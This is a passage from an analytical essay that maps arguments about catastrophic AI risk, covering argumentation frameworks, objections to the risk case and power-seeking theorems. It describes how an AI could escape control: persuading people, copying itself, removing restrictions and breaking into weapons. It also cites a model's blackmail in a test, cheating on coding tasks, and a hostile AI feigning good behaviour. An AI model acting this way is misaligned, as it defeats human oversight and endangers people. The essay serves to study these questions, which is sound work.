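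The Argument from Human Frailty is longer:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people are reckless, ignorant, malicious or otherwise frail.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore they can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are other good reasons to reduce these frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

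The conclusion that there is little need to do so is also about priority, and it even assumes that there may be a risk to reduce. Swoboda and colleagues think the fifth premise is the weak one, because people may have to study takeovers to find out which frailties matter. Calling every mistake a frailty would protect the first premise from objections, but the premise would then be true of any technology and give no guidance on what to do.

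The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument does bear on whether the catastrophe will happen. Its premises are that a dangerous superintelligence can arise only after humanity passes several checkpoints, and that people can intervene at each one. They could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid fully automating the economy, keep the superintelligence away from weapons, or switch it off. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe.

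People may not prevent something just because they can, so the argument needs a further premise that they will use at least one of these chances. With that premise, it rebuts one of Cappelen and colleagues' premises if people refuse to build a superintelligence, which is a cultural plateau, and the other if they switch one off, which is oversight. Swoboda and colleagues think most of the later checkpoints would fail, since a superintelligence could make money by trading, break into weapons systems and copy itself before anyone switched it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

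### The charge that nothing could refute the case

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, raise some objections that are easy to place on the map. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution that training won't produce the goals developers intend. Barnett and colleagues undercut the analogy by replying that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, while training adjusts every parameter of a network directly. One forum commenter answered that developers don't choose those parameters individually either, only a fairly simple score and a rule for updating the network, both of which would fit easily into DNA.

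Barnett and colleagues' main objection is broader. They consider a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They ask for some evidence for the theory, not for an existing hostile superintelligence. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. They argue that saying it may only be pretending to be harmless is like suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone.

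The best reply is that both sides should expect good behaviour today. A forum commenter argued that many arguments for AI risk are "necessarily logical rather than empirical", because the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, adds that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If a friendly system behaves well 99% of the time, and a hostile one that knows it is too weak to win does so 98% of the time, then seeing a system behave well once is weak evidence. Someone who had thought it 50% likely to be hostile would still put the chance at about 50%.

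The cookie example is also inconclusive. People trust the colleague because they know a lot about colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI.

This reply has a drawback, however. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail by an AI model in a test, cheating on coding tasks and an antisemitic chatbot as signs of alien drives. If such behaviour is evidence for their theory, its absence must be at least weak evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues don't accept the examples anyway, because humans also blackmail, cheat and express antisemitism. S.K. offers the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which developed a persona obsessed with spirals. That is harder to explain as a human habit.

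*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* makes a different version of the charge, objecting that the literature offers many routes to extinction, so whenever someone rules one out, another appears. But having many possible routes would make extinction harder to prevent, and each route can still be checked separately. The objection is fair if advocates never lower their estimate of the risk when a route is ruled out. Listing the routes in advance would let everyone see whether they lower it.

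### Six objections with addresses

In the table below, the first four objections bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The distraction objection can be raised against the further claim that the risk warrants serious concern, but it doesn't apply to an argument that ends with a prediction, like Cappelen and colleagues'. The last objection isn't about any single premise, but an advocate could answer it by showing which premises lead to predictions that can be tested now.

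| Objection | Target | Type | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress will hit a scientific barrier (discussed by Cappelen and colleagues) | The premise that AI will become extremely powerful | Rebuttal | Evidence that AI can reach dangerous abilities, or that many human-level systems would be enough |
| Useful AI systems needn't pursue goals relentlessly (Grace) | The step from having goals to having deadly ones | Undercut | Evidence that training or competition produces relentless systems |
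| The same argument would condemn corporations (Grace) | The argument as a whole | Undercut, with no particular step identified | A relevant difference between AI and corporations, stated as a premise |
| People can stop at several checkpoints (discussed by Swoboda and colleagues) | The premises that someone will build dangerous AI and that nobody will stop it | Rebuttal, if people will use their chances | Reasons to expect people to miss the danger, fail to cooperate or act too late |
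| Talk of extinction distracts from present harms (discussed by Swoboda and colleagues) | The claim that the risk deserves attention now | Attack on priority | Evidence that present harms get no less attention, or that the risk is large enough to justify the cost |
| The case is unfalsifiable (Barnett and colleagues) | The way advocates support the case | Attack on the whole method | A prediction about systems weaker than superintelligence on which advocates and critics disagree |

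## What can a graph of attacks and supports settle?

Knowing which premise an objection targets doesn't tell anyone whether the objection succeeds. Advocates reply, critics reply to the replies, and after a few rounds it is hard to say who is ahead. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, proposed a way to calculate this from the pattern of attacks alone. (The philosopher Leonard Dung, who wrote the five-premise version of the AI case, is a different person.)

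The idea comes from an old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In Phan Minh Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One complains that the other's government doesn't recognize his. The other makes the same complaint, and neither can claim victory. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has won.

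### Attacks and extensions

An abstract argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R lists which of them attack which. Let S be any subset of A, such as all the arguments a particular person accepts.

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks itself or another argument in S.
- S defends an argument if, for everything that attacks the argument, something in S attacks that attacker.
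- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An extension is a set of arguments that someone can accept together under a stated rule. Three rules matter most here.

- To find the grounded extension of a finite framework, start with the arguments that nothing attacks. Add every argument that these defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
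- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

In the quarrel about negotiations, nothing attacks the remark about terrorism, so it belongs to the grounded extension. The remark defends the speaker's first complaint against the counter-complaint, so the first complaint belongs there too. This set is also the only preferred extension.

The rules give different results when two arguments attack each other and nothing breaks the tie. For example, Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests that he was one. Here the grounded extension is empty, and each of the two preferred extensions contains one argument. The grounded rule suits a cautious person who won't take sides, while each preferred extension is a side that someone could coherently take. Every framework has exactly one grounded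 extension and at least one preferred extension, but some have no stable extension, such as a framework whose only argument attacks itself.

### Chalmers's premise in four moves

Chalmers's 2010 argument about the intelligence explosion is a good test because it is explicit and has well-known objections. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

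The last step, which Chalmers calls the amplification premise, rests on a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the first AI+ can build a successor that is better by at least the same margin, the successor can do the same, and enough repetitions lead to AI++. Chalmers calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. It would fail if returns diminished. For example, if a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

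Four arguments are enough to show how the method works:

- P: AI+ will lead to AI++ (the amplification premise).
- D: each generation's gains will be smaller than the last (diminishing returns).
- T: gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in design ability (the proportionality thesis).
- C: the better people understand intelligence, the more complexity they find, so further progress becomes harder (the complexity brake).

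The table adds one attack at a time and keeps the earlier ones.

| Attack added | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions | Status of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| D attacks P | {D} | {D} | Out |
| T attacks D | {T, P} | {T, P} | In |
| C attacks T | {C, D} | {C, D} | Out |
| T attacks C | Empty | {T, P} and {C, D} | Undecided |

At the third stage, nothing attacks C, so C is in. C attacks T, the only attacker of D, so C defends D and D is also in. Nothing in the extension attacks D, so P stays out.

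At the fourth stage every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. The set {T, P} is admissible because T attacks both C and D. The set {C, D} is admissible because C attacks T. The set {C, P} is conflict-free but not admissible, because neither member attacks D. Someone who accepts the complexity brake therefore can't also accept Chalmers's premise without finding another answer to diminishing returns. The calculation can't determine which side is right, only which combinations of claims a person can defend.

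### A published map that reached the same deadlock

The online project *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* mapped this debate to try out ways of collecting and evaluating arguments. Its map of the amplification premise starts with more objections than the example above: AI+ might not want to build successors, returns might diminish, people might prevent amplification, or resources might run out. At first the premise and the objections attack each other, which gives two extensions, one with the premise and one with all the objections.

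The mapper then adds Chalmers's replies, and the premise is in. Adding the complexity brake as an attack on the proportionality thesis puts the premise out again. Chalmers might answer that the complexity brake is a kind of diminishing-returns argument, which the thesis already defeats. The brake and the thesis would then attack each other, and the map would again have two extensions "with no clear answer". To break the deadlock, the mapper suggests examining the opposing arguments in more detail.

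Some of the map's arrows are questionable. One presents a lack of motivation as an objection to the amplification premise, but that premise only covers what will happen absent defeaters, and a lack of motivation is a defeater. It would make more sense as an objection to the unqualified prediction that there will be AI++. The map also marks this objection as defeated, because a single AI+ that greatly values building better ones would be enough. Chalmers mentions this reply, but with reservations that an arrow can't show: he says it may fail if other AI+ systems come first and control the one in question, and he considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind.

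The four-stage example has a similar weakness. Chalmers describes diminishing returns as one way the proportionality thesis could fail, so the two claims contradict each other, and the mapper decides that T attacks D and not the reverse. If they attacked each other, the second stage would have an empty grounded extension and two preferred extensions, {T, P} and {D}. Chalmers's premise would then be undecided at that stage, where the table labels it "in".

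### The last word and the evidence

In a simple chain of attacks, the status of the first argument depends only on whether the number of arguments after it is odd or even, not on how good they are. Suppose Chalmers had decades of data in favour of the proportionality thesis, and a critic mentioned the complexity brake in passing. The third stage would look the same, and P would be out until someone replied to the critic.

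A related problem is that any argument is in by default if nothing attacks it. If we delete D from the third stage, P is in again even though C has put T out, and T is the thesis Chalmers uses to support P. The graph doesn't record that P needed T for anything except answering D.

The method was designed to model the rule about having the last word, so none of this means that it is faulty. That rule makes sense in a setting such as a court, where both sides get a fair chance to reply and the exchange then ends. The debate about AI has no closing date, so someone can nearly always post another reply. A mapper who stops after Chalmers speaks would get the opposite verdict by including the next critic's reply.

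The calculation can still show which arguments affect the verdict. Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, measures this by removing an argument and recalculating the extensions. At the third stage, removing either C or D would bring P back, while removing T would change nothing. A critic who wants to keep P out therefore needs both the complexity brake and diminishing returns to withstand scrutiny. Robinson works on intelligence analysis, where gathering evidence is expensive, and recommends looking for whatever would change the conclusion in either direction. Looking only for what would produce a desired conclusion would introduce confirmation bias.

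Robinson also describes frameworks in which an argument has only a certain probability of belonging to the graph. Suppose these probabilities are 0.8 for D, 0.7 for T and 0.5 for C, that they are independent, and that P certainly belongs. At the third stage, P is in if D is missing, or if D and T are both present and C is missing, which has a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.48. This result is finer-grained than "in" or "out". It is the probability that P survives the debate, given how likely each argument is to be good enough to include, and not the probability that AI+ will lead to AI++.

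### What the arguments are made of

Other formalisms restore the content that the abstract framework leaves out. One of the best known is ASPIC+, which Prakken and de Winter summarize in *Abstraction in Argumentation*. A mapper writes down premises and rules, and the system builds every argument they allow. Premises are either axioms, which nobody can attack, or ordinary premises, which can be attacked. Rules are either strict, meaning their conclusions must be true if their premises are, or defeasible, meaning they normally hold but have exceptions.

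In ASPIC+, an undercut attacks a defeasible rule, a rebuttal attacks the conclusion of such a rule, and an undermining attack targets an ordinary premise. A mapper can also rank the arguments by strength. An undercut always succeeds, while a rebuttal or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than what it attacks. The successful attacks then form an abstract framework, and the rules for extensions apply as before.

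Chalmers says that his conclusion follows from his premises by logic and mathematical induction, so in this form the rule connecting them is strict. A critic who accepts all the premises therefore can't rebut the conclusion or undercut the inference. The natural place to attack is the proportionality thesis, which is now an ordinary premise in the argument for P. Diminishing returns and the complexity brake both undermine it, and if either succeeds, the argument for P fails too. If the critics' reasoning is defeasible, the thesis also rebuts their objections.

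Someone has to judge from the evidence whether the thesis or the objections are stronger before the software can work out which side wins. For example, Chalmers argues that small differences in human ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have created nothing of the kind. A mapper who finds this convincing could rank the thesis above the objection from diminishing returns, and a reader who disagrees would know which judgement to dispute.

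Such rankings and rules are easiest to write where an institution has already settled them. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) mentions four applications of argumentation designed for the Netherlands Police, including one that handles reports of online trade fraud. There is no agreed list of rules for what happens when machines design other machines.

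### A warning about abstraction

Prakken and de Winter consider abstraction necessary but warn against drawing an abstract graph directly from a conversation, without first working out what the arguments are and why they conflict. One of their examples concerns a hike:

- Tom says that there is time for a hike, so they should go.
- Ben says that the clouds are a sign of rain, so they should cancel.
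- Tom replies that the clouds are only early mist and the day will be sunny.
- Dan says that they aren't mist, but they won't grow, so it won't rain and the hike can go ahead.

If the exchange is drawn as a chain, Dan's argument attacks Tom's reply, which attacks Ben's argument, which attacks Tom's original proposal. The grounded extension then contains both Dan's argument for going on the hike and Ben's for cancelling it, but not Tom's original proposal. When Prakken and de Winter write out the premises and rules in ASPIC+, the hike is undecided, as it should be, because nobody has settled whether the day will be sunny, cloudy or wet. Optimists about AI often resemble Tom and Dan. One expects progress to stall and another expects rapid progress but easy alignment, so they reject each other's reasons while agreeing that people will survive. In a chain drawn from their exchange, one optimist's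 attack on the other could end up defending the pessimists' argument.

Prakken and de Winter also criticize a graph of two arguments about a medical diagnosis. The first, with a probability of 0.9, is that the patient's symptoms show a cold. The second, with a probability of 0.1, is that influenza is an option because it is common at the moment. In the graph, the influenza argument attacks the cold argument and nothing attacks it back. They try several readings of the influenza argument and find none that fits both the attack and the probabilities. If it means only that influenza is possible, it is certainly true, and 0.1 is the wrong number. If it means that the patient has influenza, the two diagnoses contradict each other, and the same statistics support a much stronger argument that the patient does not have it. It is just as easy to confuse "this system could be misaligned" with "this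 system is misaligned".

Prakken and de Winter want to keep abstract frameworks, but they point out that in real applications the original arguments are always available, so a mapper who ignores them discards information.

### Adding support

The case for catastrophic AI risk includes many supporting reasons as well as replies to objections, so a graph with only attacks leaves out much of it. Bipolar frameworks add a second kind of arrow, for support, but it is hard to decide what effect this arrow should have. Suppose a critic defeats an argument that supports another. If the supported argument requires the defeated one, as P requires T, it should fall too. If the defeated argument was only an extra reason, like Grace's point about the economic value of goal-directed AI, the supported argument should survive.

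Researchers have proposed several rules for these cases. *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments* notes that the literature on bipolar frameworks has several definitions even of conflict-freeness and admissibility. Adding internal structure to the arguments doesn't remove the difficulty. In ASPIC+, a premise supports a conclusion by being part of the argument for it, whereas in a bipolar graph the two are separate arguments joined by an arrow. Cohen, Parsons and colleagues (2018) conclude that these two notions of support do not fit together well. A mapper who draws a support arrow must therefore also say what should happen when the supporting argument fails.

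### Scores that count a repeated objection twice

Another approach replaces "in" and "out" with a strength between 0 and 1. In a method called DF-QuAD, each argument starts with a base score v₀, its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. Its attackers, with strengths v₁ to vₙ, have a combined strength of

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ).

The same formula gives the combined strength of its supporters, vₛ. With no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding value is 0. The argument's final strength is then

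- v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters;
- v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

Suppose the claim that AI systems will have dangerous goals has a base score of 0.5, and its only attacker is an objection with a strength of 0.6. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. If someone posts the same objection in different words and the mapper doesn't notice, the two attackers have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.08. A third copy would bring it down to about 0.03, although nobody has said anything new. If the claim also had a supporter with a strength of 0.6, one copy of the objection would cancel the supporter and leave the claim at 0.5, but two copies would reduce the claim to 0.38.

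Merging exact copies would fix the example, but objections often overlap only in part. The formula has no term for overlap, so the mapper has to count two related objections as either one or two. Repetition can also affect extensions. If a reply attacks one copy of an objection and the mapper forgets to draw its attack on the other, the unanswered copy is enough to keep the claim out.

It is also unclear what the numbers measure. Prakken's *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* uses Aristotle's distinction between logic, dialectic and rhetoric to separate three aspects of strength. Roughly, an argument can be strong because its premises support its conclusion, because it stands up to counterarguments, or because it persuades people. A frightening story about a rogue AI may persuade many people but barely support its conclusion, so a single score for it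 would be hard to interpret.

Several scoring methods assume that, other things being equal, an argument with fewer attackers is better, and some also reward it for having more defenders. Prakken and de Winter object that this ignores what the defenders are, since one defender that nobody can attack may be worth more than two that are open to attack. Prakken's later paper, *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength* (2024), measures strength by the number of ways in which someone could successfully attack an argument as the debate expands. Most of the principles others have proposed for argument strength fail on this account. A mapper who chooses a formula therefore also takes a position on what makes an argument strong.

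### Notations and websites

Several tools record such graphs but don't specify how to evaluate them. Robinson explains that the Argument Interchange Format came out of an international effort to let different programs exchange arguments. It represents each inference as its own node, so an undercut can attack the inference without attacking the premises. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* uses this format and draws Müller and Cannon's objection this way. Its page on Chalmers describes how the mapper draws the argument in a diagram editor and then converts the drawing into the format.

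The format can also make it too easy to merge arguments. Müller and Cannon attack their own restatement of the argument for existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's original assumes a single AI powerful enough to suppress all its competitors, and uses the thesis that AIs with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources. The restatement refers to the singularity instead of a single dominant AI, and omits the thesis. The mapper noticed these differences but considered the two arguments essentially the same and gave both inferences one identifier, so an objection to the restatement automatically became an objection to Bostrom's original.

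Argdown is a plain-text notation in which a writer lists claims, marks what supports or attacks each one, and can set out arguments as numbered premises with a conclusion. Software then turns the text into a map. Kialo is a public debating website that arranges claims as pros and cons in a tree under a main thesis. Anyone can start a debate about AI catastrophe there, and users can vote on how much each claim matters to the one above it. In Prakken's terms, these votes come closest to measuring rhetorical strength. A tree also handles an objection to two premises poorly, because the objection has to appear in two places and users may judge it differently in each.

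### Do people reason as the rules predict?

If people already evaluated arguments as these formalisms do, a map's verdict would at least be familiar to them. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether they do, using short arguments about everyday matters. One argument was that the battery of Alex's car isn't working, so the car will halt. The attacking argument was that the battery had been changed that day, so it was working. The defending argument was that the garage was closed that day, so nobody had changed the battery. Under every standard rule, the defending argument should fully restore the original one.

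Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in the original conclusion on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.9 when they saw the argument alone, 4.0 when they also saw the attacker, and 5.2 when they saw the defender as well. The defender thus restored a little over 60% of the lost confidence. An argument may still seem weaker after an objection to it has been answered than if nobody had questioned it, which none of the standard rules predicts.

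Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, recruited 390 people for three experiments. The first repeated the test and found the same fall, from 5.61 for the argument alone to 5.21 after the attack and defence. The other two looked for the cause and found no support for Prakken and de Winter's suggestion that seeing one objection makes people think of others. If that were the cause, people who had read the general rules about batteries and garages beforehand should have been more doubtful from the start, and the fall should have disappeared. Instead they were more confident at both stages, and the fall remained. Showing all three arguments at once made no significant difference.

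A simpler explanation is that many participants had a different graph in mind. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) showed Rahwan and colleagues' arguments to 27 students and 14 experts on argumentation. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the experts read the attacks as going one way, as Rahwan and colleagues had intended. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. On that reading, the original argument is undecided after the defence, so people were right not to restore their full confidence.

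Cramer and Guillaume then wrote arguments with clearer directions of attack. In one set, an encyclopaedia from 1972 states that amylase is an enzyme, a 2006 article denies it, and two studies from 2011 correct mistakes in that article. They contradict each other about whether the enzyme is active, but both defend the encyclopaedia's claim. The grounded rule leaves the claim undecided because the two studies contradict each other, while every preferred extension contains it. Cramer and Guillaume tested 130 students on sets like this one, let them discuss their answers in small groups, and recorded their final individual judgements. Preferred extensions predicted these judgements better than the grounded extension. Rahwan and colleagues had found the same in a second study, with 47 participants.

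The case for AI risk contains this pattern too. Someone claims there is still time for alignment research, and a critic replies that superintelligence will arrive within five years. One defender says it will never arrive, and another says it will take thirty years. The defenders can't both be right, but either would answer the critic. Most people would probably accept that the critic has lost, unless they can think of a third view. A mapper using the grounded rule would have to say the question is still open.

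Such results don't show how people ought to reason. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are generally poor at reasoning about probabilities, and hardly anyone thinks this refutes probability theory. A map could be useful because it corrects its readers' reasoning, but they first need to agree on which arguments attack which.

Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested whether they do. They collected 80 responses from 69 people to two invented dialogues about flu vaccines, one about hospital staff and the other about children. At each of a dialogue's five steps, participants said how much they agreed with each statement, explained why, and judged whether each later statement was a reason for or against the earlier ones.

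In the dialogue about hospital staff, the share of participants who saw all the attacks Polberg and Hunter intended never exceeded half and fell to 30% at the last step. Only 7 of 40 participants saw them all at every step. Most could tell which statements were related but had trouble saying how. The dialogue opens with the claim that hospital staff don't need flu shots, followed by the reply that staff are often exposed to the virus and would benefit from the shots. At that step, 18 participants called the reply a reason against the claim and 18 called it a reason for the claim. Polberg and Hunter attribute this to initial confusion with the task, since most participants saw an attack later on.

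Participants also saw support that the intended graphs didn't contain, and some of it couldn't be explained as one argument defending another. They expressed varying degrees of agreement and relied on their own knowledge, which they didn't always disclose. Correct new information didn't necessarily change their minds. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory, and it covered only six statements in one dialogue and eight in the other. Bensinger's argument for AI ruin, with its supporting claims and the comments underneath, is much longer.

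## Can the premises be tested in mathematical models?

An argument map shows how claims relate, but not whether they are true. In an interview announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asked for something people could test. The forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes him as saying that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world is supposed to end, and had concluded that 20 years of serious discussion had produced none. He said that with COVID and climate change, anyone can look at the models, decide whether they like them and compare them with data.

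One forum user built a small simulation and sent it to Cowen. Alignment in the simulation improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. Cowen agreed with its maker that this wasn't evidence. The result follows from assumptions about how the two skills grow, and critics doubt those assumptions. Others suggested a probability model built with the software Analytica and described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*.

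No single method suits every premise. Physicists can model nuclear fission, but no equation predicts whether a government will decide to build a bomb. Technical premises about AI might likewise suit a mathematical model, while political ones need expert judgement or wargames.

### What would an informative model have to contain?

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask which models could test a technical part of the case. Goodhart's law says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify for an AI would wipe out humanity if the AI pursued it to the extreme. An AI told to maximize the number of smiling humans, for instance, might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. The hypothesis covers only the extreme case, and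 doesn't say whether any real system could get that far. They take no position on whether it is true, but set out an argument for it:

- A1: Attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- A2: An imperfect goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its environment, because it can dismantle almost anything for resources.
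- A3: Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings.
- A4: Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful AI, because it can get around them in at least one of four ways.

The paper illustrates the four ways with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it (A4.1), copy itself to a nearby computer (A4.2), rub out the chalk (A4.3) or do something its makers never thought of (A4.4). The argument therefore has the form A1 and A2 and A3 and (A4.1 or A4.2 or A4.3 or A4.4). A critic can defeat it by refuting A1, A2 or A3 alone, but to defeat it at A4 they must rule out all four ways.

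The method comes from an analogy. Alice has built a rocket and pointed it at the Moon. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved before the rocket gets there. Predicting the flight may take calculus that neither of them knows, but they can test Bob's argument with a cruder model, as long as it represents the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the time the rocket needs. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test the argument, however accurate it is otherwise. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a model could meet them all and still leave out the Moon's diameter.

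Kovarik and colleagues derive a condition from each premise of the AI argument in the same way:

| Premise | What the model must allow | An environment that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Humans, happiness and harm are not basic elements of the model | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A2 | The agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything | A virtual conference centre whose parts are inert |
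| A3 | Some outcomes represent human extinction | A perfect simulation of a distant part of the universe without people |
| A4 | At least one of: others who react flexibly to the agent; self-copying; restrictions that are part of the environment; effects unknown to the designer | A model of Earth inside the game Minecraft |

The modeller must also have tried to make the environment reasonably accurate. Finally, for a rigorous proof, the model must be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal.

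It is hard to build a model that meets every condition in the table and can still be solved. The real world meets them all, but nobody can solve it. Each condition removes a simplification that lets experts solve some variants of poker and other problems with simple rules. For example, the modeller can't include a "harm" button, make the walls indestructible or assume that the AI will obey its restrictions.

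Kovarik and colleagues think a suitable model may have to be too complex to analyse, though they don't prove that one is impossible. They also think experiments may require building ever more powerful AI. If both are true, current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the danger is real. Critics like Barnett and colleagues would then have no test to run, but they would also have no refutation. In Kovarik and colleagues' account, researchers can still run experiments in an environment that nobody can solve, and may be able to split the question into parts with simpler models. For example, a model for studying A2 alone needs things an AI can take apart, but it doesn't need people the AI can persuade to help it escape.

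### What did Turner and colleagues prove?

A2 is based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, serve so many different goals that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this thesis for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward.

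Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room, where it can settle in position A or position B. It cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards are 3 for shutdown, 1 for A and 0 for B, it shuts down. But there are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and A or B gets it in the other four, so the agent usually stays on. The same is true of any three different numbers. When Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour an action, they are counting the ways to rearrange rewards among the states of a fixed environment.

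They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward in *s*, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. The average is over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. Either position in the room has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the higher of two random rewards.

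In general, if the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward tends to avoid any state it can never leave. In Pac-Man, with the rules unchanged, most scoring systems make staying alive better than walking into a ghost.

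These proofs assume a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, an optimal policy and a particular kind of symmetry between options. Trained systems are rarely optimal, though *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later work that extends the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents that learn their own goals. Turner and colleagues point out that developers don't choose reward functions at random. They only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

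### Would an agent with random goals seek power?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow uses decision theory to examine the thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible course of history a random score for how well it satisfies her desires. The scores are independent, and before they are drawn there is no reason to expect one history to score higher than another. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected score.

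If she makes only one choice, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is conquering the world and the other is dancing. With three or more acts and normally distributed scores, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act with predictable results. The expected score of an unpredictable act is an average over many possible histories, so it is usually close to the middle and less often the highest.

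Two further biases appear when she makes several choices in a row. In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She also leans towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others. Today's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she usually waits.

This differs from wanting to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can play it safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is much more likely to play roulette, because many more plans begin with that choice. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that his results "at best weakly" support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He adds that a choice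 can be more likely than others and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion favour round numbers, but very few will say 500,000,000.

One critic objected that modelling a single choice leaves out the point of instrumental convergence, which is to put oneself in a better position for later. Gallow replied that over several choices, two biases compete. More plans begin with a step that gains power, but those plans also leave more to chance, and he doesn't know which bias would be stronger. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation was the item on the usual list that Gallow had confirmed. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the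 thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous version.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with new theorems. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another does, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

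Tarsney's result differs from Gallow's partly because their agents can care about different things. Gallow's histories record which act Sia chose, so she may dislike the act of seizing power itself, and no two acts can lead to the same history. One option therefore can't offer everything that another does. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes. He admits that a real agent might be averse to seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power.

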